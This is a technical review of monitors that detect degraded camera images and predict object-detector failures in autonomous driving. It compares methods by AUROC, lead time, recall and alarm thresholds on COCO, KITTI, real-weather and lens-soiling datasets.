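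The manifold also had an advantage because it uses features from six layers, beginning with the first, whereas the distance methods used three later feature maps. Early layers clearly help. In the version without degradation training, using all six layers instead of only the last raised AUROC from 54% to 64% at severity 1 and from 65% to 80% at severity 5. Flows also did better on early features than on late ones under strong corruption. Computing activation histograms or Gram matrices from the first layers might therefore narrow the gap, but the study did not test this.

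The manifold's designers tested all the methods. They gave the classifiers the feature configuration that had worked best for the manifold and did not look for a better one for the strength classifier. The activation histograms, the best method without degradation training at severity 5, also come from the same group's earlier work. This is a reason to doubt the three-point lead over the classifier at severity 1, especially as a manifold built on the RT-DETR detector scored 83.88% there, less than the classifier on YOLOv10-m. It does not suggest that the lead of almost 15 points over BRISQUE at severity 5 is an artefact of tuning.

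Aher also tested their own monitor, which was trained on simulated faults, and reports that it beat image-quality, confidence and clean-feature baselines on KITTI.

### Dropout, ensembles and the detector's own confidence

The uncertainty baselines are all variance networks. The comparison does not include Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble, or the confidence of YOLOv10-m, the detector whose features the manifold method uses. The results therefore show that 45 particular scores were weak, but they provide less evidence about uncertainty methods in general.

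Evidence on whether sampling would have helped is mixed. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) found that adding dropout to variance networks made their uncertainty estimates worse, and that ensembles did not substantially improve on a single model. The detectors were trained on 70,000 driving images, and the paper suggests that so much data leaves little epistemic uncertainty to estimate. It concludes that the gains don't justify the extra computation. On that evidence, variance networks are a reasonable substitute for the slower methods.

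*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) reports the opposite ranking for semantic segmentation. On Cityscapes images with the common corruptions, ensembles and dropout gave the best-calibrated uncertainty, ahead of the entropy of a single network. Ensembles were also best on simulated driving scenes that changed gradually. Only one of the single-pass methods consistently beat plain entropy.

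Both studies measured how well uncertainty matches a model's prediction errors, not how well it separates clean frames from degraded ones, so neither can fill in the missing rows.

Image classifiers offer a closer parallel because they make a prediction for every image and have no boxes to lose. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) tests how well uncertainty separates CIFAR-10 images from corrupted copies, averaged over 19 corruptions. It reports the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing scores about 50% when the two sets are the same size. Plain classifier confidence scored 56% at severity 1 and 75% at severity 5. The best of six evidential methods scored 59% and 80%. This measure differs from AUROC, but the pattern is close to the one on COCO, where uncertainty detected mild damage poorly and severe damage moderately well. Since classifiers show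 the same weakness, lost boxes can't be the only reason detector uncertainty did poorly on COCO.

### Independent comparisons

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest independent comparison on driving images. They treated clean Cityscapes validation images as normal and tested whether monitors could separate them from versions with artificial fog or rain. Several of the monitors' scores came from a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. Their own method fits a density model, such as a flow, to features from a foundation model (a large network pretrained on varied data for general use). The table gives AUROC in percent.

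| Monitor | Dense artificial fog | Artificial rain |
|---|---|---|
| Energy (from the network's class scores) | 49 | 50 |
| Entropy | 64 | 70 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 57 | 42 |
| GradNorm | 98 | 99 |
| Flow, ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 | 93 | 97 |
| Flow, Grounding DINO | 100 | 100 |

The two studies agree that scores from a network's output are weak. Even in dense fog, entropy missed 90% of the images at 5% false alarms. (Keser and colleagues call this rate FPR95, but they define it the other way round from Becker and colleagues, so the two columns with similar names measure different things.)

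The Cityscapes and COCO results differ for flows, which were among the weakest methods on COCO. The training data may explain part of this. Cityscapes contains street scenes filmed in a similar way, so its features should fill a compact region, and fog moves an image out of that region. COCO photographs vary so much in subject, camera and lighting that a flow has to treat a wide range of features as normal. The type of damage also matters. The Cityscapes images were degraded only by fog and rain, while the COCO mixture includes a good deal of blur, which can make images look more typical.

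Severity explains another part of the difference. In light fog, the miss rate rose from 0% to 36% for the Grounding DINO flow and from 21% to 67% for a flow on CLIP features. On COCO, flows also could not separate corrupted images from clean ones at severity 1, and they improved as severity increased. But the ResNet-50 flow reached 93% in dense fog, well above the best COCO flow's 74% at severity 5, so the low COCO result should not be generalized to all flows. Images from a vehicle with a fixed camera and a limited range of roads resemble Cityscapes more than COCO.

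GradNorm, which scores an image by the size of certain gradients in the network, is absent from the COCO comparison. In Keser and colleagues' tests, it nearly matched the best flow on fog and rain but scored only 45% on street scenes with artificially inserted objects. These results would suit a degradation monitor, which should respond to poor image quality and ignore unusual content. It is still unclear whether GradNorm works on blur and noise or with an object detector. Keser and colleagues' comparison omits BRISQUE and monitors trained on degradation, and, like the COCO comparison, it ranks its authors' own method first.

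A 2024 benchmark from Johannes Kepler University (JKU) in Austria covers a wider range of camera faults. Huber's *On the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Camera-based Systems* tests out-of-distribution methods on driving images with sensor damage, dirt on the lens, bad weather and motion blur. All the methods tested had intrinsic weaknesses, and changing single pixels, as happens when a sensor ages, could noticeably alter their performance. This only partly supports the COCO finding that general-purpose out-of-distribution scores handle camera faults poorly, because the benchmark concerns how robust the methods are when images contain faults, and a fragile method can still give faulty frames a high score.

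Real changes in lighting and camera settings cause similar problems. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduces ImageNet-ES, a test set for such changes, and reports that leading out-of-distribution methods perform poorly on it. Their focus on unfamiliar content may not fully explain this, since the manifold method also failed on mild brightness changes.

Few studies compare methods from different families. *A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) criticizes earlier driving research for testing a narrow range of methods under few conditions, in some cases only methods that try to reconstruct the image. The result with the broadest support so far is that output-based scores detect mild damage poorly, a pattern seen in detection, segmentation and classification. Only one group's experiments have shown the manifold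 method outperforming a simple classifier.

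## Whether a flagged frame means a failing detector, and how to respond

A monitor that separates degraded frames from clean ones detects a change in the input, but a vehicle also needs a way to detect wrong outputs, such as a missed pedestrian. Dario and colleagues distinguish out-of-distribution monitors, which flag inputs unlike the training data, from "out-of-model-scope" monitors, which flag inputs on which a particular model is not accurate enough. Citing earlier research, they describe an input's unfamiliarity as at best a rough guide to actual errors.

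The same method can do well on one target and fail on the other. In the COCO comparison, three scores computed from detector features separated strongly corrupted images from clean ones fairly well. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested whether the same kinds of score could separate ordinary COCO images in which the detector missed a person from those in which it found everyone. The table gives AUROC in percent.

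| Score | Corrupted (severity 5) or clean | Person missed or everyone found |
|---|---|---|
| Gram matrices | 85.9 | 52.5 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 78.9 | 54.3 |
| ViM | 75.2 | 53.3 |

Detectors often miss people who are small, distant or half hidden. COCO's training images contain many such people, so an image showing them isn't unusual, and a score that measures unusualness stays low. This is a more likely reason for the drops of 22 to 33 points than the studies' different YOLO detectors and score adaptations, which are unlikely to explain them.

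### Separability and the loss of mAP

Whether degradation monitors still say something about failure is a question that Becker and colleagues address in the supplement to their study of the degradation manifold. They took 24 image-quality distortions at five levels each, which gives 120 settings. For each setting they computed the manifold's AUROC and the relative loss of mAP for YOLOv10-m:

loss = 100 · (mAP on clean images − mAP on degraded images) / mAP on clean images

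Settings that the monitor separates more easily tend to harm the detector more. The Spearman correlation between AUROC and loss, which compares only the order of the values, was 0.846. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was only 0.405.

The two differ because AUROC cannot exceed 100%, and the manifold is already close to that limit on many distortions. In 71 of the 120 settings its AUROC is above 98%. Within those last two points, the loss of mAP can still vary widely. Five invented settings show the effect:

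| Setting | AUROC | Loss of mAP |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% |
| B | 85% | 3% |
| C | 98% | 10% |
| D | 99.5% | 35% |
| E | 99.9% | 80% |

The order is the same in both columns, so the Spearman correlation is 1, but the Pearson correlation is only 0.58. From D to E, the loss more than doubles while AUROC rises by 0.4 points. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against treating AUROC as a calibrated predictor of task failure.

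The high rank correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because AUROC describes a whole set of images, whereas a running monitor has one score for one frame. The result does not show that, among equally blurred frames, the detector makes more errors on those with higher scores. Testing that would require comparing each frame's score with the objects the detector missed in that frame.

Severity could also produce much of the correlation by itself. At higher levels of a distortion, the monitor usually separates the images better and the detector usually does worse, so the two would be correlated even if the monitor could not distinguish harmful distortions from harmless ones. Computing the correlation separately at each level would reduce this effect.

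The 24 distortions come from the family that Becker and colleagues used to train the monitor. The correlation could be lower on the robustness corruptions, where AUROC is often too close to 100% to rise further. For Gaussian noise, AUROC is 99.9% at all five severities.

### Lead time on KITTI

Aher tested in May 2026 whether a monitor raises its alarm before the detector fails. The test applied each of the twelve simulated faults to KITTI validation images, with severity rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At each step, Aher recorded the Global Sensor Health Index and the mAP@0.5:0.95 of YOLOv8n, a small detector trained on COCO that played no part in training the monitor. Lead time is the gap in severity between the alarm and the failure:

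lead time = s_fail − s_warn

Here s_warn is the severity at which health first falls below 0.8, and s_fail is the severity at which mAP first falls more than 20% below its value on clean images. If the alarm comes at severity 0.1 and the failure at 0.6, the lead time is 0.5. A positive lead time means the alarm comes before the failure.

| Signal | Correlation with mAP | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
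| BRISQUE | 0.59 | none |
| NIQE | 0.73 | none |
| YOLO confidence | 0.90 | none |
| Distance from clean features | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Health index | 0.95 | 0.47 |

The distance score uses features from EfficientNet-B2, the health index's base network, without training on faults. It correlates with mAP about as weakly as BRISQUE does but still gives some warning. Confidence follows mAP closely but does not fall before it. Aher's explanation is that confidence falls only after the evidence for an object has weakened.

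Lead time depends on the threshold as well as the signal. Suppose confidence and mAP both fall by 4% for every 0.1 of severity, so the detector passes the 20% limit just after severity 0.5. An alarm set at a 20% fall in confidence gives no lead time, while one set at 5% gives a lead of almost 0.4 in severity. Whether the lower threshold is practical depends on how much confidence varies between clean scenes. A fair comparison would set each signal's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on clean frames, but Aher does not report doing so.

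The figures for the health index cover only the faults that made the detector fail. YOLOv8n lost more than 20% of its mAP under seven of the twelve faults:

| Fault | Correlation of health with mAP | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Snow | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Fog | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Lens occlusion | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Rain | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Low light | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Motion blur | 0.98 | 0.10 |
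| Exposure shift | 0.90 | no failure |
| Glare | 0.89 | no failure |
| Vignetting | 0.75 | no failure |
| Sensor noise | 0.73 | no failure |
| Defocus | −0.91 | no failure |

The seven correlations for the faults that caused failure have a mean of 0.83 and a median of 0.95. Aher does not explain how the reported 0.95 combines them. The choice between mean and median matters because confidence scored 0.90, which lies between them. Over all twelve faults, the health index has a mean correlation of 0.68.

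The index raised an alarm for all twelve faults at every threshold Aher tried, including five faults that never reduced the detector's mAP by as much as a fifth. All twelve alarms are correct if the index is meant to detect degradation, but those five are false if it is meant to detect detector failure.

Lead time also does not measure false alarms on clean frames. A monitor that flagged every frame would have s_warn = 0 and so the longest possible lead time. The threshold test gives some reason for concern about such alarms. Mean lead time was 0.44 with an alarm threshold of 0.7, and 0.47 at both 0.8 and 0.9. If the network reproduced the index formula exactly, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would trigger the alarm one step earlier for each of the seven faults and add 0.1 to the lead time. The mean did not change, so predicted health must fall below both thresholds at the same step.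 Either the network overestimates the severity of mild damage, or it already scores clean frames below 0.8.

A lead time in severity units also doesn't show how long the driver has to respond. If fog severity rises steadily from 0 to 1 over ten minutes, a lead time of 0.5 gives the driver five minutes. If the car enters a fog bank and severity rises over the same range in four seconds, the driver has two seconds. Mud that covers half the lens between one frame and the next leaves no lead time.

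### Defocus and lens occlusion

The correlation of −0.91 for defocus means health fell while mAP mostly rose. Aher notes that mAP did not fall steadily as the blur grew stronger. Blur may sometimes help a detector by removing distracting background, but the simulator could also be responsible. It sets each pixel's blur from 1/depth, then divides by the largest value in the frame. Where the normalized depth is close to zero, 1/depth is very large, so a few such pixels could get nearly all the blur and leave the rest of the image almost sharp. The image would then be labeled as severely defocused even though the detector could still find objects in it.

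For lens occlusion, the correlation is positive but only 0.25. The index weights occlusion most heavily, so health drops sharply, whereas mAP falls only when the simulated dirt covers a labelled object. Neither number is clearly the better guide to danger. If dirt hides one pedestrian in a test set with thousands of cars, mAP hardly changes, but a low health value would be right. In the many frames where dirt covers only sky, though, it would be a needless alarm.

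### Predicting missed people directly

A monitor can also learn from the detector's mistakes. Zimmermann and colleagues ran the YOLOv8l detector on 64,115 COCO images that contain people. They labelled an image unsafe if the detector missed anyone, which means that no box with a confidence of at least 0.5 matched the person with an IoU of at least 0.5. They then trained a monitor to predict the label in four steps:

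1. Take YOLOv8l's features at three scales, for small, medium and large objects.
2. Run the same image through DINO, a general-purpose vision network trained without labels, and take its 768-number summary of the scene.
3. Combine the detector's features with DINO's summary, and turn the combination and the summary into two vectors of 64 numbers each.
4. Compute the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Training makes it high on safe images and low on unsafe ones.

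The monitor has a useful default because it would practically always raise an alarm if its two vectors were random. Random vectors with 64 numbers are nearly perpendicular, and their cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√64 = 0.125. The monitor accepts an image only if the cosine exceeds 0.843, which is almost seven standard deviations above zero. This default catches unfamiliar images only if they produce random vectors. Fog could instead shift both vectors in similar ways, which could keep the cosine above the threshold.

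Zimmermann and colleagues set the monitor's threshold to reject 5% of safe images, then measured the detector's recall on the images the monitor accepts. The detector finds 64.3% of the people in all the COCO test images and 84.5% of those in the accepted images. With the best of the three feature scores in the table above, recall on accepted images is only 65.5%. The monitor's AUROC for separating unsafe from safe images is 92.9%.

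Recall measured on accepted images does not count the people in rejected ones. A photo archive can set rejected images aside, but a car on a motorway has to keep driving while its monitor rejects frames.

Part of the result may come from the monitor recognizing crowds. Suppose a detector misses each person with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. An image is then unsafe 10% of the time if it shows one person, 65% if it shows ten, and 88% if it shows twenty. A monitor could therefore predict the label quite well from the number of people. The comparison includes no baseline that counts the detector's boxes or uses their confidence, so it doesn't show how much the monitor adds to these simple signals.

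The three feature scores were also at a disadvantage because Zimmermann and colleagues fitted them only to safe images, as they acknowledge. A classifier that used the same labels but only DINO's summary reached 69.1%. Keeping both networks but replacing the angle with an ordinary classifier gave 83.7%, less than a percentage point below the full method. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from combining failure labels with the detector's own features, and little from the angle.

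On unfamiliar images the benefit is much smaller. The table shows recall in percent on COCO-O, with the threshold unchanged.

| Images | All images | Accepted by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 64.3 | 84.5 |
| COCO-O, weather | 66.1 | 71.4 |
| COCO-O, mean of six domains | 29.1 | 34.2 |

The paper's conclusion reports 85% recall on both familiar and new domains, but its results show 34.2% on the new ones. The detector still misses about two in three people in the accepted images from those domains. On the weather images, the nearest-neighbour score reached 68.3%, only three points below the trained monitor. Training on failure labels from ordinary photographs apparently helps the monitor less with bad weather than with crowds and hidden people.

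The monitor also requires running DINO alongside the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues expect this to add considerable processing time and suggest checking only every few frames of a video.

### Predicting recall at every cut-off

A monitor can estimate how the detector performs under the present conditions instead of judging one image. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, train a small network that takes the detector's features from a single image and predicts recall, precision and false detections per image at every confidence cut-off.

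They first measured those curves by running YOLOv10-Nano, a very small detector, on clean COCO images and on copies with 17 degradations at severities 3 to 5, looking only at its person boxes. This gave one set of curves for clean images and one for each degradation, 18 in all. They then labeled each training image with the curves for its condition. On 1,650 test images in 52 versions each, the predicted precision-recall curve had an average error of 0.054, compared with 0.128 for predicting the average curve for every image.

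These curves describe a condition, not an individual frame. Two equally blurred frames have the same correct recall prediction, even if one contains a large, nearby person and the other contains ten distant people. A low predicted recall therefore means that the detector often misses people in such blur, but it doesn't establish that the detector missed anyone in a particular frame. Using 32 images from the same condition instead of one reduced the error only from 0.053 to 0.044.

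The measurements also show that the type of damage is a poor guide to its effect. Knowing whether two conditions belonged to the same family, such as blur or noise, hardly helped predict whether the detector behaved similarly under both (AUROC about 55%). So a monitor that correctly reports "blur" may reveal little about how many people the detector is missing.

The predicted curves can also be used to choose a better cut-off for each image. The study judges cut-offs by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

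F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For clean images the best cut-off was about 0.27, and for pixelated ones about 0.05.

| How the cut-off is chosen | Mean F1 over 18 conditions |
|---|---|
| One fixed value, tuned on clean images | 0.6407 |
| Predicted from each image | 0.6604 |
| Looked up from the true condition | 0.6604 |
| Best possible fixed value per condition | 0.6620 |

The prediction captures more than 90% of the possible gain, which is only about two points. A better cut-off can't recover people the detector no longer detects. The training and test images also share the same 17 degradations. Predicting whole curves beat looking up stored ones on combinations of degradations that weren't in the training data, but the lookup did better on intermediate strengths of familiar degradations.

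### Setting the alarm threshold

Setting the alarm threshold on clean frames, as is done for the degradation manifold, fixes the false-alarm rate but not how much the detector's performance must drop before a true alarm. In the KITTI test, compression triggered the health alarm at severity 0.1 or lower, but the detector did not lose a fifth of its mAP until severity 0.9 or higher. That is far too early if the response to an alarm is to stop the car.

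Engineers could instead choose the threshold at which mAP has fallen by a tolerable amount. This requires annotated degraded images and makes the threshold specific to one detector. It also requires a score that rises with the damage, but the manifold's score does not rise this way for Gaussian noise.

Setting a threshold for a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of data, even when all the frames are clean. With 10,000 frames and a target of 0.1%, only ten frames lie above the threshold. That number varies by about √10 ≈ 3 by chance, so the true rate could easily be 0.07% or 0.13%. This estimate assumes independent frames, but 10,000 consecutive frames at 30 frames per second last less than six minutes and may show a single road in one kind of light. A threshold set on them might not meet the target on another road.

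The right threshold also depends on the vehicle's task. Aher's limits of 0.9 for "degraded" health and 0.6 for "critical" health are starting points that each manufacturer would have to adjust. A motorway system would need more cautious limits than a parking assistant.

### Alarms that must persist

Requiring several alarms in a row also delays true alarms. At 30 frames per second, waiting for 15 frames takes half a second, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres.

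A strict rule, such as requiring every frame in a half-second window to be flagged, can also suppress true alarms. If a monitor flags each foggy frame with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it flags all 15 frames in the window only 21% of the time. A rule that requires at least 12 of the 15 would raise the alarm 94% of the time. Neighbouring frames are not independent, so the real figures would differ, but the looser rule still tolerates an occasional missed frame.

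A second threshold for ending the alarm prevents it from switching on and off when the score hovers near the limit. With a health index, for instance, the alarm could start below 0.6 and end only above 0.7.

How long a system should wait before responding to a flagged frame depends on the fault. Spray from a lorry may clear within a second, while mud stays on the lens until it is removed. Aher's monitor evaluates each frame separately, and Aher suggests that combining frames would help it distinguish lasting dirt from a brief obstruction and detect slow changes such as gathering fog. Motion blur in a sharp bend can end before a half-second rule raises an alarm, so a system that needs to react to it would need a shorter one.

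### Handing over or using another sensor

Aher proposes stronger responses as health worsens. When health is "degraded", the vehicle could keep a longer distance to the car ahead, limit what the automation may do, or check the camera against another sensor. When it is "critical", the vehicle could warn the driver, ask the driver to take over, or bring itself to a low-risk state. The right response also depends on the type of fault, even at the same health value. At a health of 0.5, slowing down gives the detector more time if the cause is moderate fog, but it doesn't clear mud from a blocked lens.

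False alarms do less harm when the response is mild. Increasing the following distance for ten seconds without need inconveniences hardly anyone, so the threshold for that response can be low. An unnecessary handover is more disruptive, and frequent ones teach drivers to ignore the warning. Because degradation is rare, most alarms may be false even with a good monitor, which favours starting with mild responses.

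Switching to lidar when the camera image is degraded is an example of what Kees and colleagues call a fail-operational design, which keeps the full function despite the fault. It works only if the second sensor can do the camera's job and the same weather does not impair it. A second sensor is better at catching false detections than missed objects. It can check a box that the camera reports, but it can find an object that the camera missed only by searching the scene independently.

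UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping in road vehicles, requires strategies to detect and compensate for environmental conditions that shorten sensor range, such as refusing to switch on, returning control to the driver or driving more slowly. The manufacturer chooses the method and must describe it for assessment. After asking the driver to take over, the system normally has to wait at least ten seconds before it starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre. At 100 km/h, a car covers 278 metres in that time, so an alarm that comes only when the detector fails is too late for an ordinary handover. NHTSA's questions to Tesla about poor visibility are part of a defect investigation, not a technical standard. In aviation, Dario and colleagues name the European regulator, EASA, among the authorities that stress the need for out-of-distribution monitoring.

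### Lowering the cut-off on poor frames

Kees and colleagues tested a "fail-degraded" system, which keeps using the camera at reduced performance and is designed to avoid the worst kind of error. They argue that missing a pedestrian is generally worse than braking for one who isn't there, because a rear-end collision is less dangerous to people protected by a car body than a frontal collision is to a pedestrian. On poor frames, the system therefore lowers the detector's confidence threshold to keep detections it would otherwise discard.

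The cut-off depends on L, the log-likelihood that a normalizing flow assigns to twelve image properties:

cut-off = ½ · tanh(0.15 · (L − 33)) + ½, but never above 0.7

| L | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| 36 or higher | 0.70 |
| 33 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.29 |
| 25 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.02 |

The value 33 is roughly the median for the training images, so an image of average quality gets a cut-off of 0.5, well below the fixed value of 0.7 used for comparison. The system relaxes the cut-off on more than half of ordinary frames, not only on bad ones.

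Kees and colleagues trained two pedestrian detectors, YOLOv11 and DETR, on the BDD100K driving images, then compared the variable cut-off with the fixed one. The values are averages per frame.

| Measure | Fixed cut-off | Variable cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO recall | 0.428 | 0.474 |
| YOLO precision | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| DETR recall | 0.605 | 0.627 |
| DETR precision | 0.366 | 0.349 |

With a lower cut-off, YOLO's recall rose on 377 images. Its precision fell on 25 images and rose on two, where the added boxes were mostly correct. At the fixed cut-off, YOLO had tended to have lower recall on frames with a low likelihood, but its precision on them was high. A lower cut-off helps most in this situation, because on poor frames the detector mainly misses pedestrians and rarely reports ones that aren't there.

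The number 377 is less impressive than it sounds, because the variable cut-off can never exceed the fixed one. It can only add boxes, so recall could not fall on any image. The small loss of precision is more informative. But the fixed cut-off of 0.7 was very strict for YOLO, which had almost perfect precision and missed more than half of the pedestrians in an average frame. Almost any lower cut-off might have improved recall with little loss of precision. Kees and colleagues did not test a lower fixed cut-off, such as 0.5, so their result does not show that adjusting the cut-off to image quality is better than lowering it for every frame.

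The study of operating behaviour separately supports lowering the cut-off, since its best cut-off also fell under degradation. Its two-point gain in F1 suggests a modest benefit. The benefit was also limited in the German experiment, where YOLO still missed an average of 53% of the pedestrians per frame after the cut-off was lowered. A lower cut-off recovers only objects for which the network has computed a box.

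If an image is completely corrupted, the cut-off approaches zero, so almost any candidate box counts as a pedestrian. Kees and colleagues accept that the vehicle would then never start driving.

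## Real weather and unfamiliar cameras

In a corruption test, researchers add a known amount of damage to each image and compare the result with a clean copy of the same scene. Images taken in real weather have neither a clean copy nor a known amount of damage. Fog thickens and thins within a single drive, but the label for the whole drive may just be "fog". A "rainy" label can cover both a downpour and a wet road after the rain has stopped.

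Bad weather also coincides with particular places, seasons and times of day. Suppose the snowy frames in a test come from forest roads in January and the clear ones from a city in June. A monitor that responds to fir trees or white ground would separate the two sets almost perfectly, even if falling snow had no effect on its score. It would also raise false alarms on a clear winter morning. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that real weather is confounded with scene content and recording conditions.

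Real test sets are often small too. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the example of Foggy Driving, which has 101 images. If a monitor missed ten of them, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 17%.

### The degradation manifold in snow, fog and rain

Becker and colleagues tested their monitor on real weather in three driving datasets: Seeing Through Fog, BDD100K and DSERT-RoLL. In each dataset, they compared the monitor's scores for bad-weather and clear-weather frames. They trained one version of the monitor without weather effects and another with the artificial weather from the common corruption suite. The table gives AUROC in percent.

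| Real weather | Trained without artificial weather | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing Through Fog, heavy snow | 68.85 | 71.94 |
| Seeing Through Fog, dense fog | 77.37 | 81.50 |
| Seeing Through Fog, heavy rain | 78.84 | 86.66 |
| BDD100K, heavy rain | 64.96 | 88.52 |
| DSERT-RoLL, heavy snow | 85.32 | 95.31 |
| DSERT-RoLL, dense fog | 91.04 | 97.30 |
| DSERT-RoLL, heavy rain | 64.20 | 81.33 |
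| DSERT-RoLL, light snow | 51.32 | 81.02 |
| DSERT-RoLL, light rain | 60.32 | 77.62 |

Without artificial weather in training, all but one of the results are above 60%, but they are well below those on artificial corruptions. For example, the result was 98.67% for the mildest artificial fog on COCO and 77.37% for real dense fog in Seeing Through Fog. Adding artificial weather to training raised every result by 3 to 30 points.

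The choice of dataset mattered as much as the type of weather. When training included artificial weather, the result for heavy snow was 95.31% in DSERT-RoLL but only 71.94% in Seeing Through Fog. The snow, the cameras and the surroundings may all have differed, and the results don't show which of these caused the gap.

The paper gives no miss rates at a fixed false-alarm rate for the real-weather tests. If the scores of clear and snowy frames follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 71.94% would mean missing roughly 79% of the snowy frames at a 5% false-alarm rate, and 95.31% would mean missing roughly 23%. The tests also don't include the detector's accuracy in real weather, so they don't show whether it failed more often on frames with high scores.

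The gain from artificial weather was 30 points in light snow and 10 in heavy snow. In rain, the gains were almost the same at both intensities. Becker and colleagues nevertheless write that artificial weather helped less in light weather than in heavy weather. The monitor remained less accurate in light weather.

### Removing ambiguous frames by hand

Becker and colleagues looked through the rain frames and removed ambiguous ones. From Seeing Through Fog, they excluded scenes with wet surfaces but no clearly visible rain. From BDD100K, they kept only frames with strong effects, such as rain streaks, reduced visibility or marks on the windscreen. For DSERT-RoLL, they left the light-weather frames out of the main test and reported them separately.

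This selection probably raised the scores, because the removed frames looked most like clear ones. The paper doesn't give the number of removed frames. Suppose they made up half of BDD100K's rainy frames and the monitor separated them from clear ones with an AUROC of only 55%. Including them would lower the result from 88.5% to about 72%.

Some of the removals are justified. A frame showing a wet road in clear air has lost little or no visual information, so flagging it would be a false alarm for a degradation monitor. But drizzle that slightly blurs the view does degrade the frame, and a monitor on the road can't exclude such frames. The heavy-weather results therefore apply to weather that a person would notice at once.

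### Other cameras and viewpoints

A monitor trained on everyday photographs may be used with a very different camera. Becker and colleagues tested this with five other datasets, again adding artificial corruptions to clean images. VisDrone and UAVDT contain drone footage, DETRAC contains traffic footage from fixed viewpoints, and KITTI was filmed from a car. They also used the ordinary visible-light images from FLIR, a collection made mainly for thermal cameras. They did not adapt the monitor to any of these datasets.

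| Images | AUROC, severity 1 | AUROC, severity 3 | AUROC, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 88.64 | 89.75 | 97.14 |
| KITTI | 94.19 | 97.16 | 98.52 |
| DETRAC | 94.65 | 98.87 | 99.81 |
| UAVDT | 92.12 | 95.56 | 98.83 |
| VisDrone | 83.66 | 92.08 | 96.79 |
| FLIR | 82.83 | 92.72 | 96.66 |

Three of the five sets gave better results than COCO at severity 1, possibly because frames from a few similar cameras vary less than COCO's photographs, so their clean scores lie closer together. KITTI is the clearest case of transfer. The main paper describes the monitor as trained on COCO, but the supplement names only KITTI and BDD100K as outside the "training pool", so the other sets may have been used in training.

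The old alarm threshold may not work on a new camera, even if AUROC is high. If every frame, clean or degraded, scored 0.1 higher on the new camera, AUROC would stay the same, but many more clean frames could exceed the threshold.

Becker and colleagues also mixed COCO with one other dataset at a time, so that clean frames from both had to score lower than corrupted frames from both. If clean scores differed greatly between the two datasets, AUROC should drop. At severity 1, AUROC was 89.8% for COCO with UAVDT, close to the average of the two datasets' separate results (90.4%). The drop was about three points with VisDrone and with FLIR. Clean scores therefore seem to shift only moderately between these datasets, though even a moderate shift can matter at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

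### The health index on DAWN

Aher tested the Global Sensor Health Index on DAWN, a set of real traffic photographs taken in bad weather. Without training or threshold tuning on DAWN, the network recognized fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy of 84.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for each class, so classes with more images don't count more. Aher doesn't specify whether the network chose among the three types, where guessing would give 33%, or made a yes-or-no decision about each, where guessing would give 50%.

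The result shows that training on simulated weather carried over to real photographs for recognizing the type of weather, but it does not cover the health value. DAWN contains only fog, rain, snow and sand images, so it cannot be used to measure false alarms in clear weather. Aher shows examples of low health values in bad weather, but clear photographs from the same kinds of cameras might also get low values, since the network learned what clean frames look like from KITTI alone.

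DAWN also has no measurements of weather severity, so researchers can't check whether a health value of 0.5 is correct for a foggy image, whereas for simulated fog the correct value follows from the simulator's settings. Aher proposes recording visibility, dirt on the lens, lighting and detector performance together, so that researchers could compare the index with real conditions.

### Mud, blockage and ageing

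The best-known public data on real lens dirt comes from surround-view cameras. *WoodScape* (2019) introduced a dataset from four fisheye cameras on a car, including the first public data for detecting soiling. Annotators marked each part of the image as clear, transparent, semi-transparent or opaque. Thin dust can leave a region transparent, while mud or a leaf makes it opaque.

Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, examined the 5,000 public images from a collection of 76,448. The images come in runs of seven or eight consecutive frames, and the original division put frames from the same run into both the training and the test set. A network could therefore score well by recognizing a particular splash of mud. Beránek and colleagues also counted 685 images with clear labeling errors, 519 with ambiguous labels and about 1,375 with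 inconsistent ones, mostly because people disagree about where "transparent" ends and "semi-transparent" begins.

They split the data again so that no run appeared in both the training and test sets, then trained several networks to label every pixel. The best network in the main comparison labelled 94.0% of pixels correctly. An earlier method that labels small tiles had reached 87.4%, but on the full collection, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The new test set still contains the original label errors, which obscure small differences between networks.

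Unlike the monitors compared earlier, these networks learn from real dirt and human labels. Engineers could score each frame by the share of pixels the network marks as semi-transparent or opaque. Pixel accuracy doesn't give the false-alarm rate of such a score, because a few wrongly marked pixels in every clean frame may or may not push the score over the threshold.

A partly blocked lens can reduce mAP more than a broken one. *VALISENS* (Wan, Keen and colleagues, 2025) reports on-road mAP of 0.65 with a clear lens, 0.54 with a broken lens and 0.28 with a leaf covering part of the lens. Its fault classifier, trained on labelled examples, was more than 97% accurate.

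They also looked for gradual ageing by repeatedly heating and cooling cameras in an automotive endurance test. The first tests caused no significant loss of sharpness or calibration, so they designed their monitor for dirt, ice, condensation and permanent sensor faults instead. There are therefore no images of a slowly ageing camera to test a monitor on. Wan and colleagues note that public data on internal faults is generally scarce.

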